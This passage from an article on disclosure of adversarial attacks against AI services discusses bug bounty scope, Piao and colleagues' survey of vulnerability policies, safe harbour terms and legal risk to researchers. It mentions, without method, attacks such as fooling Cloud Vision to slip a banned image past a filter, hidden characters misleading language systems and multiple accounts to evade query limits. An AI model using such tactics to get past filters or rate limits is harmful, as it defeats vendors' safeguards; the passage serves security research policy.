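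By these standards, getting Google Cloud Vision to call a flower a yellow pepper probably isn't a vulnerability, but using the same attack to get a banned picture past a filter might be. Severity can vary just as much. In its severity table for AI flaws, Microsoft rates an altered input as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything. A misclassified photograph rarely leads to that. But Microsoft also recognises in its guidance on classifying AI bugs that an attack can do damage without breaking into anything, for example by making a spam filter block harmless emails.

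Google also has separate *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which in principle cover any Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Cloud Vision may well qualify, but a researcher would still have to persuade Google that a wrong label was a security problem.

About two years after the 2023 announcement, Google launched a dedicated bounty programme for AI, with rewards of up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Two of its managers admitted that the scope of the earlier rewards "wasn't always clear". By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products.

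Vendors have a reason to be selective about which reports they reward. If they paid for every wrong label, someone with BruSLeAttack could produce a large number of valid reports, and the company would learn little from each additional one. Piao and colleagues found that OpenAI excludes some AI flaws because they "cannot be fixed directly". But a researcher who finds a better attack method, rather than a harmful use of it, has nothing that qualifies for a bounty.

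A company may do little even when it receives a report. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that hidden characters could mislead their commercial language systems. The researchers got little response, and most companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

Piao and colleagues also describe proposals for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a system for passing reports on to other companies in the supply chain. Such a system would suit sparse attacks better than a bounty, because one report could reach every company that builds on the same network. It would still miss companies that use different but equally vulnerable models, and a public paper may be their only warning.

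### Legal protection for researchers

A test like the one on Google Cloud Vision can look like abuse. The researcher sends thousands of nearly identical images, and may open several accounts to see whether the service can link the accounts to each other. This could breach the terms of service even if the researcher uses only their own images and pays for every query.

Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities but only 18% of the other 120. That is about 54 companies, or one in five of the 264 in the study. Many policies are vague about what the law requires. Among those that didn't mention AI, only 9% named a specific law, and others told researchers to obey all applicable laws.

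A safe harbour may not cover the tests that matter most. One policy prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious lawyer could read as forbidding almost any realistic attack. A real attacker would open several accounts to get around a query limit, but a researcher who did the same would probably break the rules of many programmes.

Under a 2022 US Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not use the main federal anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

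This uncertainty affects which attacks researchers study. Anyone can run GRS on a public model without asking permission, while testing a commercial service involves some legal risk and may produce a result the vendor doesn't want. A vendor that wants better evidence about its service could publish a rule allowing registered accounts to make a set number of adversarial queries. It would also know which unusual traffic came from researchers.
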